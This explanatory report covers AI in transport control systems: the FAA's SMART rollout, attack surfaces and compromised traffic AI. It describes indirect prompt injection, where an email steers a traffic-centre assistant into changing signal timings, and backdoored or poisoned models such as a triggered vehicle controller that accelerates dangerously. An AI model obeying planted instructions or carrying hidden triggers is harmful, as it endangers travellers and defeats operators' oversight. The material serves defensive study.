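# AI in critical transport systems: cyberattack risks and the role of safety interlocks

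## How road, rail and air traffic are controlled, and where AI now takes part

Road, rail and air traffic control systems keep vehicles apart while letting as many as possible through. They rely on people and on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Most of that technology follows fixed rules that engineers could inspect and test. Operators are now adding AI components, which use trained models to predict, recommend or control. These components can reduce delay, but they depend on large flows of data, and an attacker who influences the data, the model or its outputs may be able to influence traffic. The oldest protection against a bad command is the safety interlock, a device or function that blocks a dangerous command or state regardless of the main controller's output. Interlocks predate AI by more than a century. How well one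 can limit the effects of a compromised AI component depends on where the component sits in the control system and what it can change.

### Three layers, and one command through each

Road, rail and air traffic control all have roughly the same three levels. Field equipment senses traffic or directs it. Roads have traffic lights and vehicle detectors, railways have signals and points (the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another), and aviation has radars and radios. Local controllers each run a single junction, station area or block of airspace, and supervisory centres oversee a whole city, line or country. "Controller" can mean an electronic device, as at a road junction, or a person, as in air traffic control.

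At the start of the evening peak, staff at a city's traffic management centre, or a timer in their software, may select a new timing plan for a main road. The plan consists mostly of three settings: the cycle length (the time before the sequence of lights repeats), the split (each approach's share of the green) and the offset (the delay between one junction's green and the next one's, which lets a group of cars meet several greens in a row). The centre sends the plan to a signal controller in a roadside cabinet, which runs it. When a detector registers a car in the side street, the controller holds the main road's green for its minimum time, then steps through yellow and a short interval of red on all sides before giving the side street its green. A separate unit in the cabinet, the conflict monitor, forces the signals to flash if it detects a forbidden combination of lights.

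On a railway, a dispatcher might want to let a late express overtake a freight train. The dispatcher selects the route on a screen, which sends a request to the interlocking, the system that prevents anyone from setting signals and points for conflicting train movements. Even if the request is urgent, the interlocking first checks that the track is clear and that no other route crosses this one. It then moves the points, confirms that they have locked, and clears the signal. The driver sees the signal beside the track or on a display in the cab. Automatic train protection applies the brakes if the train is about to exceed its permitted speed or distance.

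Air traffic control relies on people to check instructions, whereas on the railway an interlocking can block a dispatcher's instruction. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) coordinates up to 50,000 flights a day, with 5,000 aircraft aloft in the busiest periods. Its national Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, balances demand against capacity. When thunderstorms close a busy route, specialists there work out a reroute with the airlines and with the en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. Each centre divides its airspace into sectors, and the controller responsible for a sector gives the pilot the new route by radio or text message. The pilot confirms it and flies it. Software warns controllers of converging aircraft, and airliners carry their own collision-avoidance equipment, but no machine can block a controller's instruction before it reaches the aircraft.

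### The Purdue levels

Industrial engineers use a finer scale than three layers, the Purdue model, which ranks equipment from Level 0 (devices that touch the physical process) up to Levels 4 and 5 (business networks). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance issued in December 2025 by nine security agencies from seven countries, uses this model to sort the uses of AI in critical infrastructure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work with its Australian counterpart. The table below condenses the guidance's list. The last column gives rough transport equivalents, and air traffic fits least well because people do so much of its local control.

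| Purdue level | AI uses listed by CISA and its partners | Nearest transport equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Source of data for training models or spotting deviations | Vehicle detectors, points motors, radars |
| 1: local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state | Signal controllers, interlockings |
| 2: local supervisory | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators | A signaller's workstation for one area |
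| 3: site-wide supervisory | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators | City traffic centres, rail operations centres |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Workflow optimisation, including by language models and AI agents; joint analysis of OT and office data | Timetable planning, airline scheduling |

The agencies place predictive models mainly at Levels 0 to 3. They place large language models, which generate text in response to a prompt, mainly at Levels 4 and 5, where the models may work on data exported from the OT network. The list mixes established uses with potential ones, so it doesn't show what operators have installed. At Levels 2 and 3, the listed uses give a person an alert, a forecast or a recommendation, whereas at Level 1 the model can run inside the controller itself. An AI component low in the hierarchy may therefore directly control one junction, while one near the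 top may affect a whole country's traffic without directly controlling anything.

CISA and its partners also use "AI" more broadly than a transport engineer might. They include some conventional logic-based automation, though they aim their advice at machine learning, language models and agents, which raise harder safety and security problems. Here it is more useful to limit the term to components whose behaviour comes from a trained model. By that definition, an interlocking that follows fixed logic and a driverless metro that follows fixed speed rules are automatic but are not AI.

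### Safety and security

When they talk about protecting a system, transport engineers mean functional safety, which protects people and property from harm caused by equipment behaving wrongly, while computer security specialists mean cybersecurity, which protects information and systems from deliberate misuse. CISA and its partners describe cybersecurity through three properties: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the information), integrity (nobody has altered it improperly) and availability (it is there when someone needs it). They list equipment that automates the flow of vehicle traffic as an example of operational technology (OT) that can physically harm people.

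Safety and security can fail separately. If an attacker cuts communications to a stretch of railway and every signal there turns red, security has failed because the line is no longer available, but safety has held because the trains have stopped. Safety can also fail without an attack. In a well-locked traffic signal cabinet with no network connection, a worn component could let two crossing streets show green at the same time, which may cause fatal crashes.

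Safety and security engineers also reason differently about likelihood. A safety engineer can estimate how often a relay or a processor fails, and can add a second unit on the assumption that both will rarely fail in the same hour. An attacker can choose when to strike, and one intrusion may reach both units if they run the same software or accept commands over the same network. In that case, multiplying the two failure rates does not measure the risk of an attack. AI components make this problem worse. CISA and its partners warn that manipulation of an AI's data, model or software could bypass functional safety measures as well as security ones. A safety case that assumes inputs have not been tampered with therefore needs a security argument to support that assumption.

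### How much authority an AI component has

The effect an AI component can have on traffic depends on what lies between its output and the field equipment. The component may advise a person, set targets for a controller, or operate the equipment directly.

In the most cautious arrangement, AI only gives advice. Google's Green Light project, offered to cities since 2023, uses driving data from Google Maps to estimate how traffic moves through junctions and suggests changes to signal timings. City engineers decide whether to make them. Deutsche Bahn, the German national railway, has used an AI dispatching aid on the Stuttgart suburban network. When trains run late, the software proposes which should go first, and a dispatcher accepts or rejects the proposal. In both cases, someone who knows the junction or the line can reject a bad recommendation before it takes effect.

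In target-setting, no person makes each individual decision. An adaptive signal system measures traffic and keeps revising the signal timings (cycle, split and offset), and each roadside controller follows the latest values. Cities have used such systems for decades, and the older ones run on fixed formulas. A trained model may have only a peripheral role, such as counting vehicles in camera images, but its counts then change the timings without anyone reviewing each change. Similarly, in automatic train operation, a traffic management system can send a train new target times, and the onboard equipment works out how to meet them. A model that chose those times would influence every train on the line without directly controlling the brakes.

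Systems that act directly also remove the intermediate controller's discretion. Surtrac, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University first ran on Pittsburgh streets in 2012, computes a schedule for the vehicles approaching each junction and sends the signal controller commands to hold or end a green light. It uses conventional optimisation, but a trained model could do the same job. Driverless metros have run since the 1980s on sealed tracks, using fixed logic. Trained models become attractive on open track, where a train has to recognise a person or a lorry in its path. Parallel Systems, a Californian company, won approval from the US Federal Railroad Administration in January 2025 to test self-propelled freight vehicles in Georgia, with cameras that monitor the track ahead.

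An AI model that controls equipment directly, meaning with no person in between, usually still lacks full control because an interlock can limit what it does. A junction controller that takes commands from an optimiser can still enforce its minimum green times, and a self-driving train still needs the interlocking to clear its route.

An AI's formal category can also understate its influence. An advisory system comes close in practice to one that sets targets when nobody has time to examine its advice. A dispatcher with forty late trains, for example, may accept a proposal without much thought if the tool has been right all week. CISA and its partners list this dependence among the risks of AI in operational technology, because operators may miss safety-related information that the AI missed and may lose the skill to run the equipment without it.

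### SMART, a national adviser

The largest test of AI in an advisory role in US aviation began in September 2026 with SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). The system forecasts where too many flights will need the same airspace and recommends changes to routes and schedules, mostly before takeoff.

The FAA wants new flow management software partly because its information is scattered. Bryan Bedford, who heads the agency, says in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that controllers keep the airspace safe by separating aircraft, but that staff at any one FAA facility can't see the whole national picture in one place. Airlines and the FAA often plan from different data, and a conflict between their plans may be discovered only when a flight is at the gate or already in the air. On 22 June 2026 the agency awarded a 12-year contract worth about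 $875 million to Air Space Intelligence, a software company, for two systems that the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes as complementary. Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) will be the Command Center's new data backbone, and SMART is an enhancement within FMDS that uses the same data. The company expected to deploy both fully within 24 months, according to FedScoop's *FAA brings on AI, software partner for ATC modernization* (2026).

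SMART runs in the cloud and combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. According to Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center. The Command Center passes them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. The software cannot take control of an aircraft, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, also states that controllers keep this responsibility and calls the tool a "planning layer".

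On paper, this gives SMART very little authority. A poor recommendation must pass review in Washington, go through Warrenton and be accepted locally before it affects traffic, and a controller still separates the aircraft. A bad forecast is most likely to cause delay, or to put more aircraft in a sector than its staff can comfortably handle. Overloading a sector matters for safety because keeping aircraft apart depends on human attention.

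The value of the reviews depends on what the reviewers can see. A manager who has just spoken to a short-staffed shift, or who can see a storm moving faster than forecast, has grounds to refuse a reroute. Someone who only checks a recommendation against the data that produced it can catch a faulty inference but will probably miss a faulty input. This is a practical concern in the FAA's design because FMDS is to supply the data for traffic management generally as well as for SMART. Putting everything on one platform solves the problem of scattered screens and spreadsheets, but it also removes some of the accidental cross-checking that separate sources allowed.

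The FAA began limited use of the AI system on 21 September with flights at the three main Washington-area airports (Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington). Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman, called for a suspension the same day in *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026). Graham (2026) reported on 2 October, in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries, but Beyer later helped lead a broader protest. In a letter dated 9 October, Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) and some two dozen colleagues asked the FAA to pause the rollout. They had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and several sources had told them that frontline staff learned of the rollout only days ahead, or not at all. They also cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving AI and objected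 to the choice of Washington, where a collision between an airliner and a military helicopter had killed 67 people in January 2025.

The FAA went ahead with the expansion, adding en route centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, and on 10 November it announced that it would use SMART in the airspace of all 22 centres. Pope reported that, by the agency's count, 180 flights had by then taken new routes with the tool's help, and that on average they were ten minutes shorter and burned just under 80 gallons less fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day over the fifty days since launch, in a system that handles more than 45,000 flights daily. The savings may well be real, but 180 flights are too few to show how the tool would perform during widespread disruption across the country, and fuel savings don't measure safety. A count of the recommendations that specialists and local managers turned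 down, with their reasons, would be better evidence of whether human validation works.

The timing is hard to reconcile with the FAA's plan for a 90-day evaluation. If the 90 days began at the launch, 40 remained when the agency announced the expansion. The lawmakers had asked about the evaluation and about the standards SMART would have to meet before it went national. Ryan (2026) pointed out in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training.

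The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, has a narrower complaint: it had no role in SMART's design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). The union's president, Nick Daniels, has described SMART as preplanning and said that humans will go on separating aircraft. The lack of involvement matters for safety because the FAA's safety argument depends on people recognising and refusing bad advice, and controllers know better than most what a bad reroute looks like from inside a sector. House Democrats have asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to review the rollout. The chief executives of Delta and American have backed the tool, although airlines had earlier warned that an abrupt transition could cause needless cancellations.

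Three days after the national announcement, a ground stop (an order that holds flights at their departure airports) disrupted travel across the country. Officials said that SMART had nothing to do with it, according to the Associated Press' *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026). To determine whether the software contributed to a disruption, investigators would need a record of what it recommended, who approved the recommendation and what the local facility then did.

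## What an attack surface is, and what an AI component adds to it

Anyone who tampered with one of SMART's data streams might change what the software recommends. Those streams are part of what security engineers call the system's attack surface. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an attack surface as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Signal cabinets and railway control rooms had attack surfaces long before AI. An AI component usually enlarges them, but how much danger this adds depends on what an attacker can reach through the new entry points.

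### How to measure an attack surface

Howard, Pincus and Wing introduced the earliest measure of an attack surface in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, which counted a system's "attack opportunities" instead of its known bugs. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) refined this into a metric in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, using three kinds of resource. Entry and exit points are the parts of a program that receive data from outside or send it out. Channels are the connections an outsider can use, such as a network socket. Untrusted data items are stored files or records that both the program and an attacker can reach, so an attacker can plant something for the program to read later.

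An entry point can be indirect. At a road junction, the routine that reads a vehicle detector is a direct entry point. The routine that decides when to end the green light is an indirect one, because it uses the detector's readings but doesn't communicate with the detector itself.

Manadhata and colleagues consider a simple count misleading, because some entry points are far more useful to an attacker than others. They divide each resource's damage potential by the effort an attacker needs to gain access to it, then add up the results separately for each kind of resource:

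$$\left\langle \sum_{m \in M} \frac{d_m}{e_m},\ \sum_{c \in C} \frac{d_c}{e_c},\ \sum_{i \in I} \frac{d_i}{e_i} \right\rangle$$

Here *M* is the set of entry and exit points, *C* is the set of channels, *I* is the set of untrusted data items, *d* is damage potential and *e* is effort. A routine scores higher if it runs with full administrator rights rather than ordinary ones, or if anybody can call it without a password.

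The metric is meant to compare similar systems, such as two versions of one product. Its inventors demonstrated it on email and file-transfer servers, where damage meant the privileges an attacker would gain. In transport, damage also has to include physical effects on the street or track. *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) extends the approach to systems that combine computers with physical equipment. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) scores each exposed interface of OpenClaw, an AI agent, by multiplying four factors: the probability that an attack succeeds, the importance of what it would reach, the extra privilege the attacker would gain, and how long the interface stays exploitable. With either formula, one powerful and easily reached entry point can outweigh many minor ones.

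### Vulnerability, threat and risk

Suppose a signal cabinet has a network port. The port is part of the attack surface even if nothing is wrong with it. If the controller obeys commands from the port without checking who sent them, it has a vulnerability, which NIST's *vulnerability* entry defines as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. A former contractor with a grudge and a working password is a threat, which NIST's *threat* entry defines as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. Risk, according to NIST's *risk* entry, typically depends on how much harm an event would do and how likely it is.

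Each of these can change without the others changing. Removing the port shrinks the attack surface. Fixing the controller so that it checks its senders removes the vulnerability but leaves the port in place. A safety interlock leaves the attack surface, the vulnerability and the contractor as they were, but it lowers the risk if it limits the harm a successful attack can do.

### Where AI lets attackers in

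A trained model needs data, and much of it comes from equipment or companies that the transport operator doesn't control. With Google's Green Light, for example, data from the phones in people's cars indirectly affects a city's signal timings. The city's own sensors are exposed too. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, treat the whole path from roadside sensors to the signal controller as an attack surface, because corrupted readings can lead directly to a poor choice of green. They cite earlier work in which falsified vehicle data changed signal decisions.

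An attacker can act much earlier through the training data. If a railway trains a delay forecaster on a year of train-movement logs, someone who can edit those logs can influence forecasts months later without touching the live system. The data store is also an exit point, because attackers can steal what it holds. CISA and its partners warn that network diagrams, equipment inventories and descriptions of control logic stay useful to attackers for years, and that readings used to train a model may persist inside it.

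A trained model is stored as a file, and anyone who can replace that file can change how the component behaves. A camera that counts vehicles might receive a new model from its manufacturer every month, and the same update might go to hundreds of junctions. An engineer can spot a two-second green by reading a table of signal timings, but nobody can check a neural network's millions of numerical weights that way. The city therefore depends on knowing where the file came from and testing how the model behaves.

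Many models, including SMART, run in the cloud, which makes the connection as important as the model. If a cloud service decides when a junction's lights turn green, an attacker who cuts the link removes the service's control, and one who alters the data on it could change the commands. Vendors' staff often need a connection too. For example, a company that predicts failures in a railway's points motors may log in to retune its model as the equipment ages. Remote maintenance was a security weakness before AI. In a security primer for transport agencies, the US National Academies describe maintenance laptops connected directly to control systems, bypassing firewalls, often without the owner knowing which machines or people were involved.

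Language-model agents add an entry point with little precedent in transport control. Conventional software treats the text of an email as data, but a language model may treat a sentence in it as an instruction. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in material the model will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. For example, an assistant at a traffic centre might read contractors' emails about roadworks and draft diversions. If it can also change signal timings, a stranger may be able to change them by sending it an email. Under the 2007 metric, this attack has high damage potential and requires almost no effort.

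The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, warns that every component of an agent, including its tools, memory and outside data sources, widens its attack surface. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems.

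### One junction, before and after

An invented junction runs stored timing plans by the clock, with no detectors and no network connection. The city then puts its timing under the control of a cloud-based AI service that also runs the city's other junctions, and keeps the old plans in the cabinet as a backup. The table lists the places where an attacker could get something in or out. "Changes the lights" means that an attacker could alter the signal timings. In both versions, the conflict monitor guards against forbidden combinations of green lights.

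The scores are also invented. Damage is 1 if the attacker can only read data, switch between stored plans or put a proposal before an engineer; 2 if they can influence timings at one junction; 4 if they can set timings at one junction or influence them across the city; and 8 if they can set them across the city. Effort is 1 if any member of the public can carry out the attack, 2 if it takes an ordinary password or some equipment, and 4 if it takes a cabinet key or access to a well-guarded system.

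| Entry or exit point | Fixed-time junction | Cloud AI junction | Changes the lights? | Damage ÷ effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet keypad | Present | Present | Yes | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 |
| Port for a maintenance laptop | Present | Present | Yes | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 |
| Radio time signal | Present | Present | Yes, while a stored plan is running | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
| Cameras | Absent | Present | Yes, through the model | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |
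| Purchased vehicle-location feed | Absent | Present | Yes, through the model | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 |
| Training data store | Absent | Present | Yes, after the next retraining | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 |
| Model file and updates | Absent | Present | Yes, through the model | 8 ÷ 4 = 2 |
| Cloud link to the cabinet | Absent | Present | Yes, directly | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 |
| Vendor's remote-access account | Absent | Present | Yes | 8 ÷ 2 = 4 |
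| Language-model assistant that reads residents' complaints | Absent | Present | Only if an engineer approves its draft | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| Export of traffic statistics | Absent | Present | No | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |

The count rises from 3 to 11, and nine of the eleven can change the lights without anyone's approval. The weighted total rises faster, from 2.5 to 15. (Manadhata and colleagues would keep separate totals for their three kinds of resource, but one is enough here.) Over a quarter of the new weighted total comes from the vendor's account, which gives access to every junction in the city with an ordinary password. Protecting that account better would improve security more than deleting the statistics export, although only the deletion would reduce the count.

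Much of the increase has little to do with machine learning. A conventional optimiser in the same cloud would also need cameras, a vehicle feed, a command link and vendor support. Only the training data, the model file and the language-model assistant are there because the system uses AI, and they account for 4 of the 12.5 points added. Still, a city that connects an isolated junction to use AI takes on the whole increase. If the junction already had a conventional network connection, the increase would be smaller.

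### Do more entry points mean more risk?

A common argument against putting AI into control systems runs as follows:

1. An AI component adds entry points.
2. Each new entry point gives attackers a way to do harm that they did not have before.
3. The AI component makes nothing else in the system safer.
4. Therefore, adding an AI component raises the risk.

An AI component adds entry points. Even a small model inside an existing controller adds a model file, though it may add little else if it uses sensors already in place.

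The claim that each entry point brings new harm is much weaker. *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers* (Gao and Liu, 2026) reports 17 flaws in three signal controllers, two of which had undergone field trials, in Helsinki and Orlando. An attacker with no password could trigger four of the flaws over the network. Four more required permission to send detector messages, and one required local engineering access. Seven arose in ordinary operation or after a fault, with no attacker involved, and the researchers did not establish a route by which an attacker could use the last one. The count of 17 therefore overstates the number of ways in, but not the safety problem, since flaws that appear in normal operation can also hurt people.

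Some of the flaws led the software to command conflicting green lights or cut short the interval that lets vehicles clear the junction. However, Gao and Liu did not test the monitors in the cabinets, so their results do not show whether these commands would change the lights drivers see.

Operators can also restrict what an attacker can reach from an entry point. When ransomware struck San Francisco's transit agency in 2016, the separation between its office and control networks limited the effect on physical control systems, according to the National Academies. Counting entry points can also be misleading. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the example of uninstalling security software, which reduces the attack surface without necessarily improving security.

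The count is still useful. The same survey discusses measuring only the part of the surface that attackers have actually used, but notes that they may use a different part in future. That caution is more important now that AI tools let attackers try a greater variety of paths, as CISA warned in an alert covered in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026). Attackers are already searching the internet for exposed controllers, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), so obscurity is poor protection for these devices.

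An AI component can make a transport system safer. Li and colleagues built a model that sits between the sensors and the signal controller and reconstructs corrupted traffic readings before the controller uses them. In simulations based on data from real cities, it cut average travel time by about 7% under attack and 13% when sensors failed. They also ran it for nine hours with physical sensors and a commercial signal controller. All its recommendations stayed within the permitted plans, and it was available for 99.79% of decisions, which shows that it can run fast enough for a real junction.

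But this defence depends on another system to detect suspect readings. Li and colleagues also did not test attacks on training data or model parameters. The repair model has both, so a city that installed it to guard against bad sensor readings would have another model file to protect.

Security specialists quoted in Alspach's *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (2026) expect AI to make specialised equipment both easier to attack and easier to defend. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, also calls for AI-enabled defences in OT. These are reasons to use AI to monitor a network, but they lend little support to giving an AI component control of the signals, because a city can use AI for monitoring without also giving it control.

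So an AI component raises the risk when it opens a path that attackers can realistically reach, that path leads to equipment that can do harm, and the component's protective effect does not offset the added exposure.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

Much of the advice that CISA and its partners gave in December 2025 is meant to close such paths. The advice is voluntary and has four principles: understand AI, consider whether a particular use in OT is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The agencies tell operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job, and to consider what it would take to protect the larger attack surface. They also list ten risks, which the table applies to the invented junction.

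| Risk | The agencies' concern | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Attackers manipulate data, models or software | A false vehicle feed extends the wrong green |
| Data quality | Poor training data makes a poor model, and a central data store helps attackers plan | A faulty camera teaches the model that a busy street is empty |
| Model drift | Accuracy falls as conditions depart from the training data | A new school changes the morning traffic |
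| Lack of explainability | Staff struggle to diagnose errors or audit decisions | Nobody knows why the side street waited four minutes |
| Operator workload | False alarms distract staff or cause needless downtime | Repeated camera alerts hide a real fault |
| Regulatory compliance | The law may require an audit trail that AI makes hard to produce | The city can't explain the timings before a crash |
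| Dependency | Staff miss what the AI misses and lose manual skills | Engineers forget how to write a timing plan |
| Interoperability | AI and older equipment use different protocols or data formats | The service misreads an old controller's fault codes |
| Complexity | Extra parts make trouble harder to trace | The cloud, the feed and the cabinet all pass their checks while traffic backs up |
| Reliability | AI makes errors and can invent information | The assistant reports a road closure that doesn't exist |

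Only the cybersecurity entry is mainly about attackers, but the problems described in several of the others would help an attacker go unnoticed. Staff who are used to a model that drifts and whose decisions can't be explained may mistake tampering for the model's ordinary errors. The agencies are unusually firm about reliability, saying that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

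The main architectural advice from CISA and its partners is that the control network should push data out to the AI service without giving the service any lasting way back in. If the service can log in to the control network to collect data, an intruder in the service may be able to use the same connection. Data bound for business networks should travel over one-way links and pass through a holding area that staff can audit. At the invented junction, the cabinet would send traffic counts to the cloud, and an engineer would enter any new timings at the cabinet by hand. The cloud service would still have its cameras, feeds, model file and vendor account, but an intruder could use them to change the lights only if the engineer accepted a bad recommendation.

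That arrangement works for an AI that only gives advice, but not for a service that picks each green as vehicles arrive, because the service's commands have to come back in. For such cases the agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone notices. But a person can't approve every green at a busy junction. Where AI continually updates control logic, the agencies suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state that bring a person in. For example, a cabinet could let the service set greens of 10 to 50 seconds and hold anything else for an engineer. Those limits would have to be stored in the cabinet, because an intruder in the cloud could change limits stored there. The guidance offers little more on live control, and its worked examples are about forecasting maintenance.

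Operators should also be able to switch the AI off. Some OT devices now come with AI built in, so a city could acquire an AI component through a routine replacement. Some of these devices need an internet connection to work. The agencies recommend contracts that specify what AI a product contains, where the model runs, and when the operator can disable or enable its AI features. They also suggest asking whether the product can work on site without a constant link to the vendor. If it cannot, the operator may have to switch off the whole device to switch off the AI.

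Finally, CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should set performance and safety thresholds for the switch, and their emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. The invented junction can easily fall back on its stored timing plans. Manual operation is much harder to sustain. In a SANS Institute survey cited by the OT Cyber Coalition, only 15% of respondents thought their organisations could fully keep up manual operations beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

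A threshold can also miss an attack. If an intruder makes the AI choose green times that are bad for traffic but still between 10 and 50 seconds, the threshold will not trigger the cabinet's fallback to its stored plans.

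## What it means for a transport AI to be compromised

An attacker compromises an AI component by influencing its inputs, model or outputs. At the invented junction, that could mean reporting cars that don't exist, tampering with the file that turns traffic counts into green times, or changing a green time on its way to the cabinet. Any of these could give an empty road 40 seconds of green, which is within the cabinet's limits. But the three attacks leave evidence in different places and need different repairs. Reinstalling a clean model, for example, would not correct a false vehicle feed.

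### False inputs, altered models and replaced outputs

When an attacker falsifies a model's live inputs, the model still responds as it was trained to, and engineers who test it will find nothing wrong. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Wang, Wang and Ban) surveys attacks that feed false data to vehicles, roadside equipment and the messages between them. It uses the term "data poisoning" for false data introduced either while a model is learning or while it is making live decisions. The difference matters to operators because false live data stops misleading the model once the attack ends, whereas a model that learned from false data stays wrong until someone retrains or replaces it.

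An attacker can alter a model by tampering with its training data or changing the finished model file. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) warns that crowdsourced traffic data is vulnerable because any malicious user can contribute to it. *TrojanTO* (2025) describes two ways a model can be altered without access to its original training. An organisation may download a ready-made model that somebody has tampered with, or an employee with legitimate access may alter one in-house.

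The hardest alteration to find is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Stop-and-Go* (2020) demonstrated one in a controller that sets a vehicle's acceleration to smooth out congestion. The altered controller kept reducing congestion until the trigger appeared, then accelerated dangerously. The paper defines a backdoored model as one that, with high probability, matches the original on ordinary inputs and comes close to the attacker's chosen output on trigger inputs. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, concludes that observation rarely exposes such attacks because they typically preserve normal behaviour. Months of normal operation are therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

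An attacker can replace a model's outputs even when the data and the model are both sound. The model calculates a sensible green time and its log records it, but the signal cabinet receives a different one. On a railway, the attacker might change the model's proposal on a dispatcher's screen. The same attack would work on a conventional optimiser, and research on learning-based signal control mostly leaves it out.

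### Telling an attack from an ordinary fault

Detectors break, cameras get dirty and models drift. The symptoms can look much like an attack.

| What the attacker changed | What an operator would see | Ordinary fault it resembles | A check that could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Choices that suit the traffic on the screen but not the traffic in the street | A failed or badly placed sensor | Compare the readings with a sensor the attacker doesn't control |
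| Model | Correct readings followed by poor choices, perhaps only on rare occasions | Drift, or a bug in an update | Run the recorded inputs through a trusted earlier copy of the model |
| Outputs | Lights or orders that differ from the model's own log | A communications fault, or a cabinet rejecting a command | Compare the model's log with a record made at the cabinet |

None of these checks is conclusive. Comparing the model with an earlier copy on recorded inputs helps only if the copy predates the tampering and the inputs include the trigger. Drift usually builds up over weeks, whereas an attack can start in a minute, but a patient attacker could make the change gradual enough to look like drift.

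*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) defines robustness as stable and efficient performance under dynamic, uncertain and adversarial conditions alike. This definition suits an engineer who wants traffic to keep moving whatever the cause of the disruption. It suits an investigator less well, because an attacker, unlike a broken detector, may change its behaviour when the operator responds.

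Some false data is impossible to distinguish from normal variation. Ghafouri and Koutsoukos (2016), in *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks*, studied a junction where a computer, with no traffic lights, coordinates approaching vehicles. Their detector works out where each vehicle could be, given its last reported position and its commanded speed, and measures how far the new report falls outside that range. It subtracts a small allowance *b* from that distance to get *z*, and keeps a running total:

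$$C_k = \max(0,\; C_{k-1} + z_k)$$

The detector raises an alarm when *C* exceeds a threshold. With an allowance of 1 metre and a threshold of 5 metres, reports 2 metres out of range each add 1 metre to *C* and trigger the alarm on the sixth report. Reports 1 metre out add nothing. A lower threshold restricts an attacker more but produces more false alarms on streets where readings are noisy, so designers rarely set it to zero.

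At such a junction, false positions that escape the detector could cause a collision. Ghafouri and Koutsoukos therefore designed a supervisor that tracks every position a vehicle might occupy and permits only movements that are safe for all of them. They proved that the true position is always among those tracked if the attack is shorter than a known limit and the vehicle's first reported position is genuine. A less sensitive detector causes more delay for drivers, because it leaves more possible positions and the supervisor has to hold vehicles back more often.

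### How a learning controller chooses a green

Most experiments on compromised signal control use reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually comes to favour those that earn more. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, describe a typical controller for a four-way junction. Its state, meaning the information it receives, is 16 numbers: the queue length in each of eight lanes and how long the first vehicle in each has waited. Its action is to choose one of eight phases, which are sets of movements that can safely have green together. It chooses again every ten seconds, and if the phase changes, three of those seconds are yellow. The reward is

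$$r_t = \frac{WT_{t-\Delta t} - WT_t}{200} + \frac{QL_{t-\Delta t} - QL_t}{40}$$

where *WT* is the total wait of the vehicles at the head of each lane, in seconds, *QL* is the total number of queued vehicles, and Δ*t* is the ten-second interval. If the total wait falls from 100 to 60 seconds and the queues from 20 vehicles to 16, the reward is 40/200 + 4/40 = 0.3. Training adjusts the controller to maximise rewards over time, with later rewards counting for slightly less.

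A simpler junction shows how false vehicle counts can reverse the choice of which phase gets the green. It has two phases, north–south and east–west. Each green lasts 20 seconds and clears one vehicle every two seconds, up to ten vehicles. The reward is the number of vehicles cleared. The example ignores new arrivals and the time lost to yellow.

| Counts sent to the controller | North–south queue | East–west queue | North–south green would clear | East–west green would clear | Choice |
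|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 | East–west |
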